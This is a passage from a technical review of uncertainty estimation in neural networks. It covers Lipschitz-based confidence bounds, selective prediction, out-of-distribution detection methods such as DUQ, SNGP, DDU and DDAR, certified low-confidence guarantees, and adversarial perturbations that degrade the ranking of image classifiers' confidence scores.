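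A label is more informative where the data are denser. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give an example with λ = 10 in which each input has a fixed label, 0 or 1. Half the data lie on a fine grid with neighbours 0.01 apart. Neighbours' label probabilities can differ by at most 0.1, so neighbours must have the same label, and one labelled point determines the labels of the whole grid. The other half lie on a coarse grid with neighbours 0.1 apart, where every labelling is possible, so a labelled point gives no information about the other points. A learner can therefore be certain about half the data and know almost nothing about the rest.

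### The number of labels needed

Covering a space with small cubes takes more cubes with each added dimension. At r = 0.05, it takes 400 cubes in two dimensions and about 10 trillion in ten, most of which will contain no labelled point.

The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest labelled point, shows the same growth without using cubes in its predictions. If x′ is the nearest labelled point to x, their labels differ with probability

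η(x)(1 − η(x′)) + (1 − η(x))η(x′) ≤ 2 min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) + λ‖x − x′‖

The minimum on the right is the error rate of the best possible prediction at x. Cesa-Bianchi (2024), in *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor*, bounds the average distance to the nearest of m labelled points in the cube [−1, 1]^d, which gives

error rate ≤ 2 · (Bayes error) + 4λ√d · m^(−1/(d+1))

The table shows how many labels make the last term at most 0.05 when λ = 1.

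| Dimensions | Labels needed for this bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 1.4 million |
| 10 | about 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 26 | about 3 × 10⁷⁰ |

Real images occupy only a small part of pixel space. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet photographs vary in only 26 to 43 dimensions, although each has 150,528 pixel values. It also finds that the amount of data a classifier needs is closely related to this lower dimension, while the number of pixels matters little. But even 26 dimensions would make the nearest-neighbour bound useless.

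The bound can be too pessimistic for a particular dataset. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) shows that if the labels contain no noise, the error rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/m once the sample size m exceeds a critical value. That value is about the product of λ and the width of the data, raised to the power of the dimension, so it can be enormous. For smaller samples, some distributions keep the nearest-neighbour error rate above a fixed level. Trained networks often do well with far less data, so real images must have more structure than the Lipschitz assumption describes, and a proof that uses only that assumption cannot exploit it.

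### The unknown constant

The confidence bound also depends on λ. With λ = 3 instead of 1, the guaranteed confidence in the example falls from 0.84 to 0.70, and above λ = 5.8 it is below one half. λ may be large for image classification. The small lesion in the earlier example changes a scan by only 0.12, so if it changes the correct label from healthy to diseased with certainty, λ is at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3.

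Data can show that a proposed λ is too small, but not that it is large enough, because the label probability might change abruptly between sampled inputs. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that when some inputs to a simulation remain unsampled, data can give a lower confidence bound on the Lipschitz constant of its average output, but not an upper one. Keslin sets out to prove that the lower bound approaches the true constant as the sample grows, but with a finite sample the bound may still be below the constant.

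*Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion in statistics. Researchers have to choose the constant before seeing the data, because estimating it from the data cannot give much shorter intervals that are still valid. The paper recommends reporting results for a range of constants. For an uncertainty score, an engineer could report the largest λ at which a prediction still meets the required confidence.

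### Predicting where all consistent classifiers agree

In *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, Khosravani (2026) assumes that the classifier is smooth, rather than the label probabilities. The method keeps the encoder fixed and considers every possible head, the part of the network that turns a feature vector z into logits f_c(z). It starts with a known pool of unlabelled inputs, obtains labels for a few of them, and predicts another input's label only if all heads consistent with those labels agree.

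The margin of class c is its logit minus the largest rival logit:

M_c(z) = f_c(z) − max_{k≠c} f_k(z)

A head predicts c where this margin is positive. Khosravani considers the heads whose margins have a Lipschitz constant of at most L and are at least a_i for the correct class at each labelled point z_i. L and a_i come from a head trained on those points. For a linear head, L can be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes.

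These conditions limit every margin from both sides. If labelled point i belongs to class c, the margin of c is at least a_i there and falls by at most L per unit of distance. The lower envelope takes the best such limit:

M_c(z) ≥ max over labelled points of class c of (a_i − L‖z − z_i‖)

Now let labelled point i belong to a different class y. There the logit of y exceeds that of c by at least a_i. Since y is one of c's rivals, the margin of c is at most −a_i, and it rises by at most L per unit of distance. This gives the upper envelope:

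M_c(z) ≤ min over labelled points of other classes of (−a_i + L‖z − z_i‖)

A negative upper envelope rules out class c, because no head under consideration can predict it there. If only one class remains, every head must predict that class.

For example, let the features be single numbers, with a labelled cat at 0 and a labelled dog at 1. Set both a_i to 1 and L to 4. The table shows the possible margins at other positions.

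| Position | Margin of cat | Margin of dog | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 to 2.6 | −2.6 to −0.6 | cat |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 2.2 | −2.2 to −0.2 | cat |
| 0.4 | −0.6 to 1.4 | −1.4 to 0.6 | reject |
| 0.5 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | reject |
| 0.9 | −2.6 to −0.6 | 0.6 to 2.6 | dog |

The system predicts cat below 0.25, dog above 0.75, and rejects everything in between. In its basic form, with the same L for all classes, the method copies the label of any labelled point closer than a_i/L. The same point also rules out all other classes by giving them a negative upper envelope, although Khosravani writes that they remain to be ruled out and that being within this radius therefore does not by itself determine the label.

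The rule is thus a threshold on a Lipschitz uncertainty score, defined as minus the largest value of a_i − L‖z − z_i‖. The system accepts an input when the score is negative. Treating accepted predictions as new labels cannot extend the certified region. In the example, the cat at 0.2 has a guaranteed margin of 0.2, so its radius is 0.05 and its certified region also extends no further than 0.25.

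### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Khosravani tested the method on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and the 26,032 test images of SVHN, a collection of house-number digits. The features came from a ResNet-18 trained on each dataset's training images and were scaled to unit length. Khosravani compared three ways of choosing which images to label. Greedy selection repeatedly picks the image with the most uncovered images within a fixed radius. The k-center method repeatedly picks the image furthest from those already chosen. Random selection does not use the features. The table shows the largest share of images for which the method could certify a label.

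| Dataset | Selection | 0.5% labelled | 1% labelled | 2% labelled | 5% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | greedy | 80.4% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 51.5% | 69.2% | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | k-center | 13.9% | 21.3% | 29.7% | 42.1% |
| SVHN | greedy | 77.9% | 72.1% | 68.2% | 60.8% |
| SVHN | random | 68.2% | 62.6% | 77.9% | 84.4% |
| SVHN | k-center | 33.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

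With 100 CIFAR-10 images labelled (1%), greedy selection certified labels for 82.5% of the pool. The encoder had already trained on the separate training split, so this doesn't mean that 100 labels are enough to learn CIFAR-10. K-center probably did badly because it tends to select isolated images, which have few neighbours to certify.

Greedy selection covers at least 63% as many images as the best possible selection of the same size, counting an image as covered if it lies within the fixed radius of a labelled one. But its certified coverage on SVHN fell from 77.9% to 60.8% as the number of labels grew tenfold. Certified coverage could fall because the head was retrained on each new set of labels, which changed its margins and L. If L and the a_i had stayed fixed, adding labels to an existing set could not have reduced certified coverage, because extra labels can only rule out more heads.

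Khosravani reports that the method's trade-off between risk and coverage was competitive with that of thresholds on softmax scores, and often better, at the coverage levels the method could reach. Softmax thresholds could reach higher coverage.

### When agreement implies correctness

If one of the heads under consideration labels the whole pool correctly, every certified label is correct, because that head assigns the same label. More generally, if a family of classifiers contains a perfect one, any label on which all members consistent with the data agree must be right. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues state this principle, which El-Yaniv and Wiener had published in 2010.

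Coverage can still be poor even when the family contains a perfect classifier. Suppose each classifier assigns label 1 to numbers above some cutoff and label 0 to the rest. All consistent classifiers agree outside the gap between the largest number labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1, and this gap shrinks as data accumulate. Now suppose instead that each classifier assigns label 1 to exactly one number and label 0 to all others. If every number in the sample is labelled 0, the consistent classifiers disagree on every unseen number, however large the sample is.

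Without a perfect head in the family, all heads can agree on a wrong label. In the cat-and-dog example, suppose the image at 0.1 shows a dog. Every head with L = 4 gives cat a margin of at least 0.6 there, so the system certifies the wrong label. A correct head's cat margin would have to fall from at least 1 to at most 0 over a distance of 0.1, which requires L to be at least 10. Choosing L = 10 would remove this error but reduce the certified radius from 0.25 to 0.1. The trained head's L does not show how steep a correct head would have to be. If the encoder maps a cat and a dog to the same feature vector, no head can label both correctly, whatever its L.

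An engineer who doesn't know the right L can still check the certified labels by labelling a random sample of the accepted images, as in the held-out method. If the certified labels are correct for all 299 images in a sample, the selective risk is below 1% with 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, this check would take about three times as many labels as the 100 used to produce the certificates.

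## Does a Lipschitz encoder help a network notice unfamiliar inputs?

An encoder with a small Lipschitz constant can still give an unfamiliar input the same feature vector as a familiar one, so no score computed from the features can distinguish them. Preventing this requires a lower bound on the distance between the features of different inputs, in addition to the usual upper bound. Several methods published since 2020 are designed to impose both bounds, and their constraints improved detection in several experiments. But the main networks in those experiments do not meet the conditions of the theorem meant to explain the improvement, and a method without the constraints detects unfamiliar images about as well.

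### Feature collapse

In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) called it feature collapse when an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to the features of familiar ones. They pointed out that smoothness cannot prevent it, because a constant function, h(x) = c, satisfies every Lipschitz bound.

Ordinary training can even encourage collapse. In one of their examples, an input has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, both usually between −3 and 3, and the label depends only on the sign of x₁. The best classifier ignores x₂, so it treats the input (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0). This is correct if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, but if x₂ is a patient's blood value, an input with x₂ = 1000 should be flagged. The labels are not enough to determine which case applies, so a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs also needs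 an assumption about which changes matter.

A bi-Lipschitz encoder assumes that all changes matter. For some positive L₁ and L₂, it satisfies

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

for all x and x′. Suppose the uncertainty score s(x) is the distance from h(x) to the nearest training feature, and D(x) is the distance from x to the nearest training input. Applying the two inequalities to each training input gives

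L₁ · D(x) ≤ s(x) ≤ L₂ · D(x)

With a threshold t, the system therefore accepts every input within t/L₂ of the training data and rejects every input further away than t/L₁. If L₁ = 0.5, L₂ = 2 and t = 1, it accepts everything within 0.5 and rejects everything beyond 2. Without the lower bound, the system still accepts every input within t/L₂, but it might never reject anything.

### What a residual network can preserve

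The usual way to obtain a lower bound is a residual network, whose blocks compute x + g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant α, the block's output can move by at most 1 + α times the movement of its input. The triangle inequality also limits the movement from below:

‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α) · ‖x − x′‖

For α < 1 this is positive. The correction g can cancel part of the movement but not all of it. Applying both limits to n blocks in sequence gives

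L₁ = (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + α)ⁿ

The choices g(x) = −αx and g(x) = αx reach the two limits. The table shows them for twelve blocks.

| α | L₁ | L₂ | L₂/L₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 | 531,441 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,213 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 | 0 | 4,096 | no limit |

At α = 0.5, the system might have to accept every input within a certain distance of the training data, yet be guaranteed to reject only inputs half a million times further away. A useful guarantee requires a small α, which keeps each block's output close to its input. At α = 1 the lower bound falls to zero, because g(x) = −x makes the block's output zero for every input.

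These bounds also assume that the input and the features have the same number of dimensions. A continuous encoder that reduces the number of dimensions must give some different inputs the same features. For example, suppose a continuous encoder maps each point on a circle to one number. The difference between a point's number and the opposite point's number reverses sign when the point moves halfway round the circle. Since this difference changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere, so two opposite points get the same number. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this result to any continuous map from a sphere in d + 1 dimensions to d numbers.

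A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a ResNet-18 reduces them to 512 features. Every point on a sphere of radius 0.5 around the uniform grey image is a valid image. At least two images on this sphere that are a distance of 1 apart therefore have exactly the same features. Changing every value in an image by one step moves it just over a fifth of that distance. The result holds for every continuous encoder with these input and output sizes, regardless of training.

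Natural images may lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full input space, and an encoder could preserve distances on that surface. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) relies on this possibility. But an unfamiliar input such as noise may lie elsewhere, so preserving distances on the surface would not guarantee that the network notices it.

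Liu and colleagues also want the encoder to preserve distances that reflect meaning, such as similarity of content. Their bound does not provide this, because the spectral norms in the proof measure Euclidean distance between inputs, which for images is distance between pixel values. Pixel distance is a poor guide to content. The 1-Lipschitz detector of Béthune and colleagues was built to measure distance from the training images, but its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 57.4%.

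### DUQ and its gradient penalty

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, was an early attempt to prevent collapse in a single network. It learns a centre e_c for each class and compares the features with it through a Gaussian kernel:

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

W_c is a learned matrix for class c, n is the number of entries in e_c, and σ sets the width of the kernel. The network predicts the class with the largest kernel value. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) gives the uncertainty score as 1 − max_c K_c(x). Unlike softmax probabilities, the kernel values can all be close to 0 at once, which makes the score high.

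Training pulls the features of each image towards the centre of its class. A perfect fit would place all images of a class on one point, which is itself a collapse. To counteract this, the training loss includes the penalty

λ · (‖∇_x Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. It is two-sided because it discourages slopes below 1 as well as above 1.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes the penalty as limiting the Lipschitz constant of the layers to 1, but the penalty applies to the sum of the kernel values. The difference matters near a class centre, where the kernel is flat. With n = 512 and σ = 0.1, the settings in the library *probly* (2026), the kernel's slope is only 0.062 where its value is 0.99. If the other kernels are negligible, W_c h(x) must change by about 16 units per unit of input in some direction for the total slope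 to be 1. The penalty therefore makes the encoder steep around the training images, which may be why unfamiliar inputs end up away from the centres.

But the penalty constrains the slope in only one direction. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a slope of 1 everywhere, yet it gives (1, 0) and (1, 1000) the same value. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this gap, call their explanation speculative and rely on experiments instead.

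With the two-sided penalty, DUQ trained on two interleaved crescents of points was confident only near the training data. Without the penalty, or with a penalty only on slopes above 1, it was also highly confident far from the data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN's house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the two-sided penalty raised AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network of the same design had an AUROC of 0.906, so much of the improvement only brought DUQ up to the level of that network. An ensemble of five softmax networks reached 0.933.

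The effect was much smaller when the network was trained to classify photographs of clothing and had to detect handwritten digits as unfamiliar. AUROC was 0.948 without the penalty, 0.955 with the best penalty weight and 0.934 with the largest.

The penalty also makes training slower and less reliable. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 103 seconds with the penalty and 27 without it. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality with a larger network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and attributes the failure to the gradient penalty. DUQ trained successfully after spectral normalisation replaced the penalty and the setup was carefully tuned.

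### SNGP and its spectral cap

The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) of Liu and colleagues combines a residual encoder with an output layer that measures distance from the training features. The output layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data. Its variance at x is

v(x) = 1 − kᵀ(K + ρI)⁻¹k

where k lists the kernel values exp(−d²/2) between x and each training input, K contains the same values for all pairs of training inputs, d is the distance between two feature vectors, and ρ is a noise term. With one training input and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 0.09 at distance 0, 0.67 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. At the same time the logits approach zero, so the class probabilities become equal.

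To keep the computation manageable, SNGP replaces the kernel with the dot product of about a thousand random cosine features. Cosines do not fade with distance, so with 1,024 of them the approximate kernel between two distant points fluctuates around zero by about 0.03 instead of vanishing. The journal version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), notes periodic artefacts of this kind in a one-dimensional test.

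Liu and colleagues' formal definition requires uncertainty to rise with the average squared distance to the training inputs. This fails when the data form separate clusters. Suppose half the training inputs are at −10 and half at 10. The average squared distance is 200 at either cluster but only 100 at 0, where there are no data. A score that met the definition would therefore be lowest in the empty middle. The variance of a Gaussian process is highest there, so SNGP's output layer does not meet the definition, which is an advantage. A definition based on distance to the nearest training input would match what they intended.

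SNGP caps the estimated spectral norm of each weight matrix in the encoder at a chosen value, c. The theorem requires every residual function g to have a Lipschitz constant below 1. But in the image experiments, which used a 28-layer Wide ResNet, Liu and colleagues set c = 6 because smaller caps on convolutions reduced accuracy. Each of the network's twelve blocks contains two convolutions, so the cap allows g a constant of up to 36, before counting batch normalisation. The actual constant might be smaller, but nothing ensures that it is below 1. The network also averages its final features over all image positions, so different arrangements of the same parts can have identical features.

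According to the journal version, a network that reduces the number of dimensions cannot strictly preserve distances, and strict preservation is probably undesirable anyway because a tight limit pushes each block towards copying its input. The paper therefore treats c as a setting to be tuned for a compromise.

Even so, the cap improved detection. Liu and colleagues trained the network with and without each component and measured the AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Like AUROC, it is higher when a score ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, but it also depends on how many there are of each. The last row is for BERT, a language model that Liu and colleagues trained to recognise 150 kinds of chatbot request and tested on requests of other kinds.

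| Familiar / unfamiliar data | Neither | Spectral cap only | Gaussian process only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.781 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.835 | 0.859 | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| Chatbot requests | 0.757 | 0.733 | 0.831 | 0.880 |

Adding the cap to a network with the Gaussian-process layer improved every result by 0.014 to 0.055. Adding it to an ordinary network helped on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100 or the chatbot requests. So the cap is most useful when the output layer measures distances, as Liu and colleagues argue.

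A lower bound does not easily explain the result for BERT, however. Liu and colleagues capped only the pooler, a single layer near the end, because they thought the pretrained layers already preserved distances well enough. The pooler is not a residual block, so although a cap on its spectral norm keeps it from stretching distances, the layer can still collapse them. A weight matrix of zeros would satisfy any cap. Yet adding the cap raised AUPR from 0.831 to 0.880. Perhaps the cap keeps the features at a scale that suits the kernel, or acts as a regulariser.

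The score in these tests is K/(K + Σ_k exp(z_k)), where K is now the number of classes. It ranks inputs exactly as the energy score does, and its Lipschitz constant with respect to the logits is at most 1/4. Liu and colleagues chose it because it depends on the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards.

### Density scores: DDU and Density-Softmax

Mukhoti and colleagues' Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) keeps the softmax classifier and measures familiarity separately. According to *probly*, DDU applies spectral normalisation to a residual encoder, then fits a Gaussian to each class's features. The score is the negative log of the combined density, so it is high where training features are rare. The entropy of the softmax output is a second score, for inputs that are familiar but ambiguous.

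With a single class, DDU's density score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so it has no global Lipschitz constant with respect to the features, even though DDU uses spectral normalisation to control distances. The score keeps growing as features move away from the training features, whereas DUQ's score approaches 1 and SNGP's variance levels off. But if the encoder maps an unfamiliar image to a common feature vector, the density there is high and DDU accepts the image with confidence.

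Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, aim only for the upper bound. Their method multiplies the logits by the estimated density of the features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

p(x) = softmax(density(h(x)) · z(x))

Where the density approaches zero, the logits do too, and the class probabilities become equal. Bui and Liu say that their guarantee covers distance between features, not between inputs, so it does not rule out collapse. Their proof that uncertainty rises with average distance also assumes the features follow a single bell curve in one dimension. The two clusters at −10 and 10 are a counterexample to the general claim.

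A gradient penalty pushes the encoder's largest stretching factor towards 1 at the training images. Bui and Liu used Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip method to estimate an upper bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant. The estimated bound was 4.5 million without the penalty and 2.8 million with it. These bounds may be very loose, but they give no evidence that the constant is close to 1.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the penalty raised accuracy from 77.0% to 79.2% and reduced calibration error from 0.086 to 0.060, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. A less steep encoder may well respond less to noise and blur. This comparison did not test unfamiliar classes. On that task, the complete method performed about as well as SNGP. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its AUPR was 0.910 against house numbers, compared with 0.923 for SNGP, and 0.804 against CIFAR-10, compared with 0.801 for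 SNGP.

### DDAR and the case against the constraint

In 2021, Postels and colleagues questioned whether such single-network methods were practical, because they were poorly calibrated on changed data. Published figures support this criticism for some of the methods. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Liu and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.183 for DUQ, 0.153 for an ordinary network and 0.090 for SNGP. In Bui and Liu's comparison, DDU had the same error as their ordinary network, 0.153, because its density score does not change the class probabilities.

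Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, argue that gradient penalties are slow, that spectral normalisation works only with residual layers, and that neither ensures that the features keep the information that identifies an input. Their method, DDAR, drops the Lipschitz constraint. It compares each feature vector with 64 or 256 learned prototypes by cosine similarity, applies an exponential function to the similarities, and passes the results to a kernel like DUQ's. Extra terms in the loss keep the prototypes different from one another and discourage the network from relying on only one.

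The theoretical argument that small Lipschitz constants increase collapse is weak. It relies on a theorem that a function with a small constant varies little when its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. But halving every feature vector halves the constant and all the distances, so a system that also halved its threshold would make the same decisions. Collapse depends on the ratio L₁/L₂, which this rescaling does not change.

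Zhang and colleagues also state that DDAR preserves distances, but their inequality is only an upper bound, which a constant function would also satisfy. Cosine similarity gives (0.4, 0.3) and (4, 3) the same value, so DDAR cannot distinguish features that differ only in length. The upper bound itself fails near zero unless features have a minimum length.

The experimental evidence is better. The table shows the AUROC for detecting SVHN's house numbers. MIR, a method by Postels and colleagues, is designed to keep features informative about the input instead of controlling distances.

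| Method | Constraint on the encoder | CIFAR-10 familiar | CIFAR-100 familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | none | 0.928 | 0.763 |
| DUQ | gradient penalty | 0.939 | 0.777 |
| SNGP | spectral normalisation | 0.940 | 0.821 |
| DDU | spectral normalisation | 0.936 | 0.826 |
| MIR | informative features | 0.912 | 0.788 |
| DDAR, 256 prototypes | none | 0.949 | 0.829 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | none | 0.947 | 0.832 |

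DDAR beat SNGP by 0.008 on CIFAR-100, less than the 0.019 standard deviation of SNGP's results across runs. On the chatbot requests, the two methods tied at 0.969. Zhang and colleagues say that every method used a small, fully connected network designed for two-dimensional toy data, but such a network could hardly classify 96% of CIFAR-10 correctly. With that reservation, the comparison suggests that a network without a Lipschitz constraint can match the constrained methods. It doesn't show whether adding a constraint to DDAR would improve it.

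### Does the constraint cause the improvement?

The DUQ and SNGP experiments each compare versions of the same method with and without the constraint, so they show that adding it can improve detection. They do not show that a lower Lipschitz bound causes the improvement. DUQ's penalty does not imply such a bound, and neither does a cap of 6 on convolutions or a cap on BERT's pooler. A direct test would vary how far apart the encoder keeps familiar and unfamiliar inputs, while holding feature scale and accuracy fixed, and check whether detection changes.

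The explanation has nevertheless become standard. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, ranks SNGP among the strongest single-network methods and attributes this partly to spectral normalisation, which it describes as keeping inputs that are far from the training data far away in feature space. Experiments support the ranking, but the description is stronger than the theorem justifies for the networks that Liu and colleagues tested.

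Many systems now start from a pretrained encoder, and adding a Lipschitz constraint would mean retraining or altering it. Distance scores can work on these encoders without the constraint. Müller and Hein improved the Mahalanobis distance score for 41 of 44 ImageNet networks by only scaling the features to unit length.

Distance scores are less dependable for predicting whether a pretrained encoder's features will lead to correct answers, since an input's familiarity doesn't determine how hard it is to classify. In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2026) call an input's feature vector reliable if classifiers built on the encoder's features for various tasks are accurate on that input. Existing scores, including distance from reference data, correlated with this reliability in some settings, but the correlation varied widely and was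 often negative.

Park and colleagues instead compare several encoders and count how many of an input's nearest neighbours the encoders agree on. This score needs no Lipschitz constraint, and it correlated positively with accuracy throughout their experiments. When there is only one encoder, they create the others by adding small random noise to its weights.

### Far from the training data

If a score lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant L, the Lipschitz bound does not limit how much the score can differ between two inputs more than 1/L apart. For the prototype classifier with L = 10, that distance is only 0.1, while two CIFAR-10 images whose values typically differ by 0.2 are about 11 apart. An unfamiliar image that far from the training images could therefore have any score from 0 to 1, even though the training images have low scores.

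The upper bound can prevent the system from rejecting an unfamiliar input that is close to the training data. If a training image scores 0.05 and the threshold is 0.3, the system must accept every input within 0.25/L of that image, familiar or not.

Softmax scores can also fall as an input moves away from the data. With the cat, dog and bird weights from the first section and an encoder that outputs its input unchanged, the input (2, 1) has logits 2, 1 and 0 and a score of 0.335. Ten times further from the origin, at (20, 10), the logits are 20, 10 and 0 and the score is 0.000045. The score's Lipschitz constant is at most 0.53, so excessive steepness doesn't explain the fall.

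Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that the same happens in ReLU networks generally. A ReLU network is linear within each of a finite number of regions. Along a ray from the origin, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there each logit is a straight line:

z_k = a_k · s + b_k

where s is the distance along the ray. If one class has the largest slope a_k, its lead over the others grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1. A smaller Lipschitz constant limits the slopes and so delays this, but the limit is the same. The theorem applies to inputs of any size. Pixel values are bounded, so no two CIFAR-10 images are more than about 55 apart, and the theorem alone does not show that a network is confident on any valid image.

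Scaling features to unit length stops the logits from growing, but it does not make the score rise. In the prototype classifier, the feature vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (80, 60) have the same score. DUQ's kernel and DDU's density do respond to distance in feature space, and so does SNGP's output layer, apart from fluctuations caused by its cosines. All three methods can still fail if the encoder maps a distant input to familiar features.

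### Certifying low confidence around unfamiliar inputs

A certificate can guarantee that confidence stays low near a particular unfamiliar input. A Lipschitz score provides such a certificate directly, because when the system rejects an input, it also rejects every input within the certified radius.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, the 2020 paper that introduced the GOOD method, calculates the limit differently. GOOD passes the range of possible pixel values through the network layer by layer, which gives an upper limit on the confidence anywhere in that range. Training then lowers this limit for a collection of unfamiliar images, so that the network gives them low confidence and the certificate is useful.

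Another approach separates the detector from the classifier. Liu and colleagues derive the ideal form of such a combination. If nothing is known about the labels of unfamiliar inputs, equal class probabilities minimise the worst possible loss. With two classes, for example, the Brier score adds up the squared errors of the probabilities. A prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 could lose 1.62, while equal probabilities always lose 0.5. For K classes, the combined prediction is

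p(y | x) = q(x) · p_classifier(y | x) + (1 − q(x))/K

where q(x) is the probability that x is familiar. No class can then have a probability above q(x) + (1 − q(x))/K, however confident the classifier is. ProoD, which Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein published in 2022, builds its certificates on this formula, so only the detector needs provable bounds and the classifier can be an ordinary accurate network.

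Suppose the detector assigns q = 0.02 to a noise image and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. Within 36/255 of the image, q is at most 0.09, so with ten classes the confidence is at most 0.18. But if the detector assigns q = 0.95 to an unfamiliar photograph, the confidence can be as high as 0.955. The certificate keeps confidence low only near unfamiliar inputs that already get a low q, and whether they get one depends on the detector's training, not on its Lipschitz constant.

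## How do scores behave under attack, and what have certified methods achieved?

Perturbations too small to see can make a network more confident in its errors than in its correct predictions, without changing any predicted labels. Training on attacked images reduces the damage, but only certified methods provide proofs, and those proofs either cover only very small perturbations or require a lot of computation. In principle, a reject option can at most double the size of the perturbations that a classifier withstands.

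### Attacks that spoil the ranking

Most adversarial attacks try to change the predicted label. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked only the uncertainty score. Their perturbations lower the network's confidence in correct predictions and raise it in wrong ones. The attack shrinks or drops any perturbation that would change a label, so accuracy stays the same and an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

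The table shows the AURC, for which lower is better, when the attacker has full access to the network. The numbers at the top are the largest allowed change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random ranking has an AURC equal to the error rate ρ. The worst ranking, which gives every error higher confidence than any correct prediction, has an AURC of about ρ(1 − ln ρ). The first three rows are for ImageNet and the last is for CIFAR-10.

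| Score | No attack | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | Random ranking | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ResNet-50 | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.240 | 0.582 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet-50s | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.134 | 0.511 | 0.222 | 0.556 |
| MC Dropout, MobileNetV2 | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.343 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.640 |
| SelectiveNet, ResNet-18 | 0.0050 | 0.0055 | 0.0117 | 0.150 | 0.052 | 0.205 |

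With a perturbation of 0.0005, an eighth of a display step, the softmax and dropout scores already rank predictions worse than chance. At 0.005, just over one display step, all three ImageNet scores rank predictions almost as badly as possible. With another network, EfficientNet-B0, almost all of the 20% most trusted predictions under attack are wrong.

SelectiveNet learns its own rejection score during training, for a chosen coverage. At the 64.8% coverage in this test, its selective risk rose from 0.12% to 7.96%. Of the network's 517 errors on the 10,000 test images, it therefore accepted about 516, up from about 8.

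The attacks also work without access to the network's weights. Galil and El-Yaniv used other ResNet-50s as stand-ins for the target, and perturbations of 0.0005 still doubled the target's AURC to 0.142. The attacker needs to know which predictions are wrong, but could make a good guess using a more accurate model. Perturbations of 0.0005 disappear when software rounds an image to ordinary 8-bit values, so they threaten only systems where an attacker can alter the values after rounding, whereas a perturbation of 0.005 can survive it.

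Such small changes are enough because the attack only has to change the order of the scores, which doesn't require moving any image across a decision boundary. A Lipschitz bound limits the change in each score to Lε, but L would have to be small. Changing every value of a 224×224 colour image by 0.0005 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.19, so L would have to be at most 0.26 to keep every score within 0.05 of its original value.

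### Attacks on unfamiliar inputs

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, considered attackers who don't know the correct labels. Such an attacker can lower the uncertainty of every input so that the system accepts predictions a person should check, or raise it to overload the people who do the checking.

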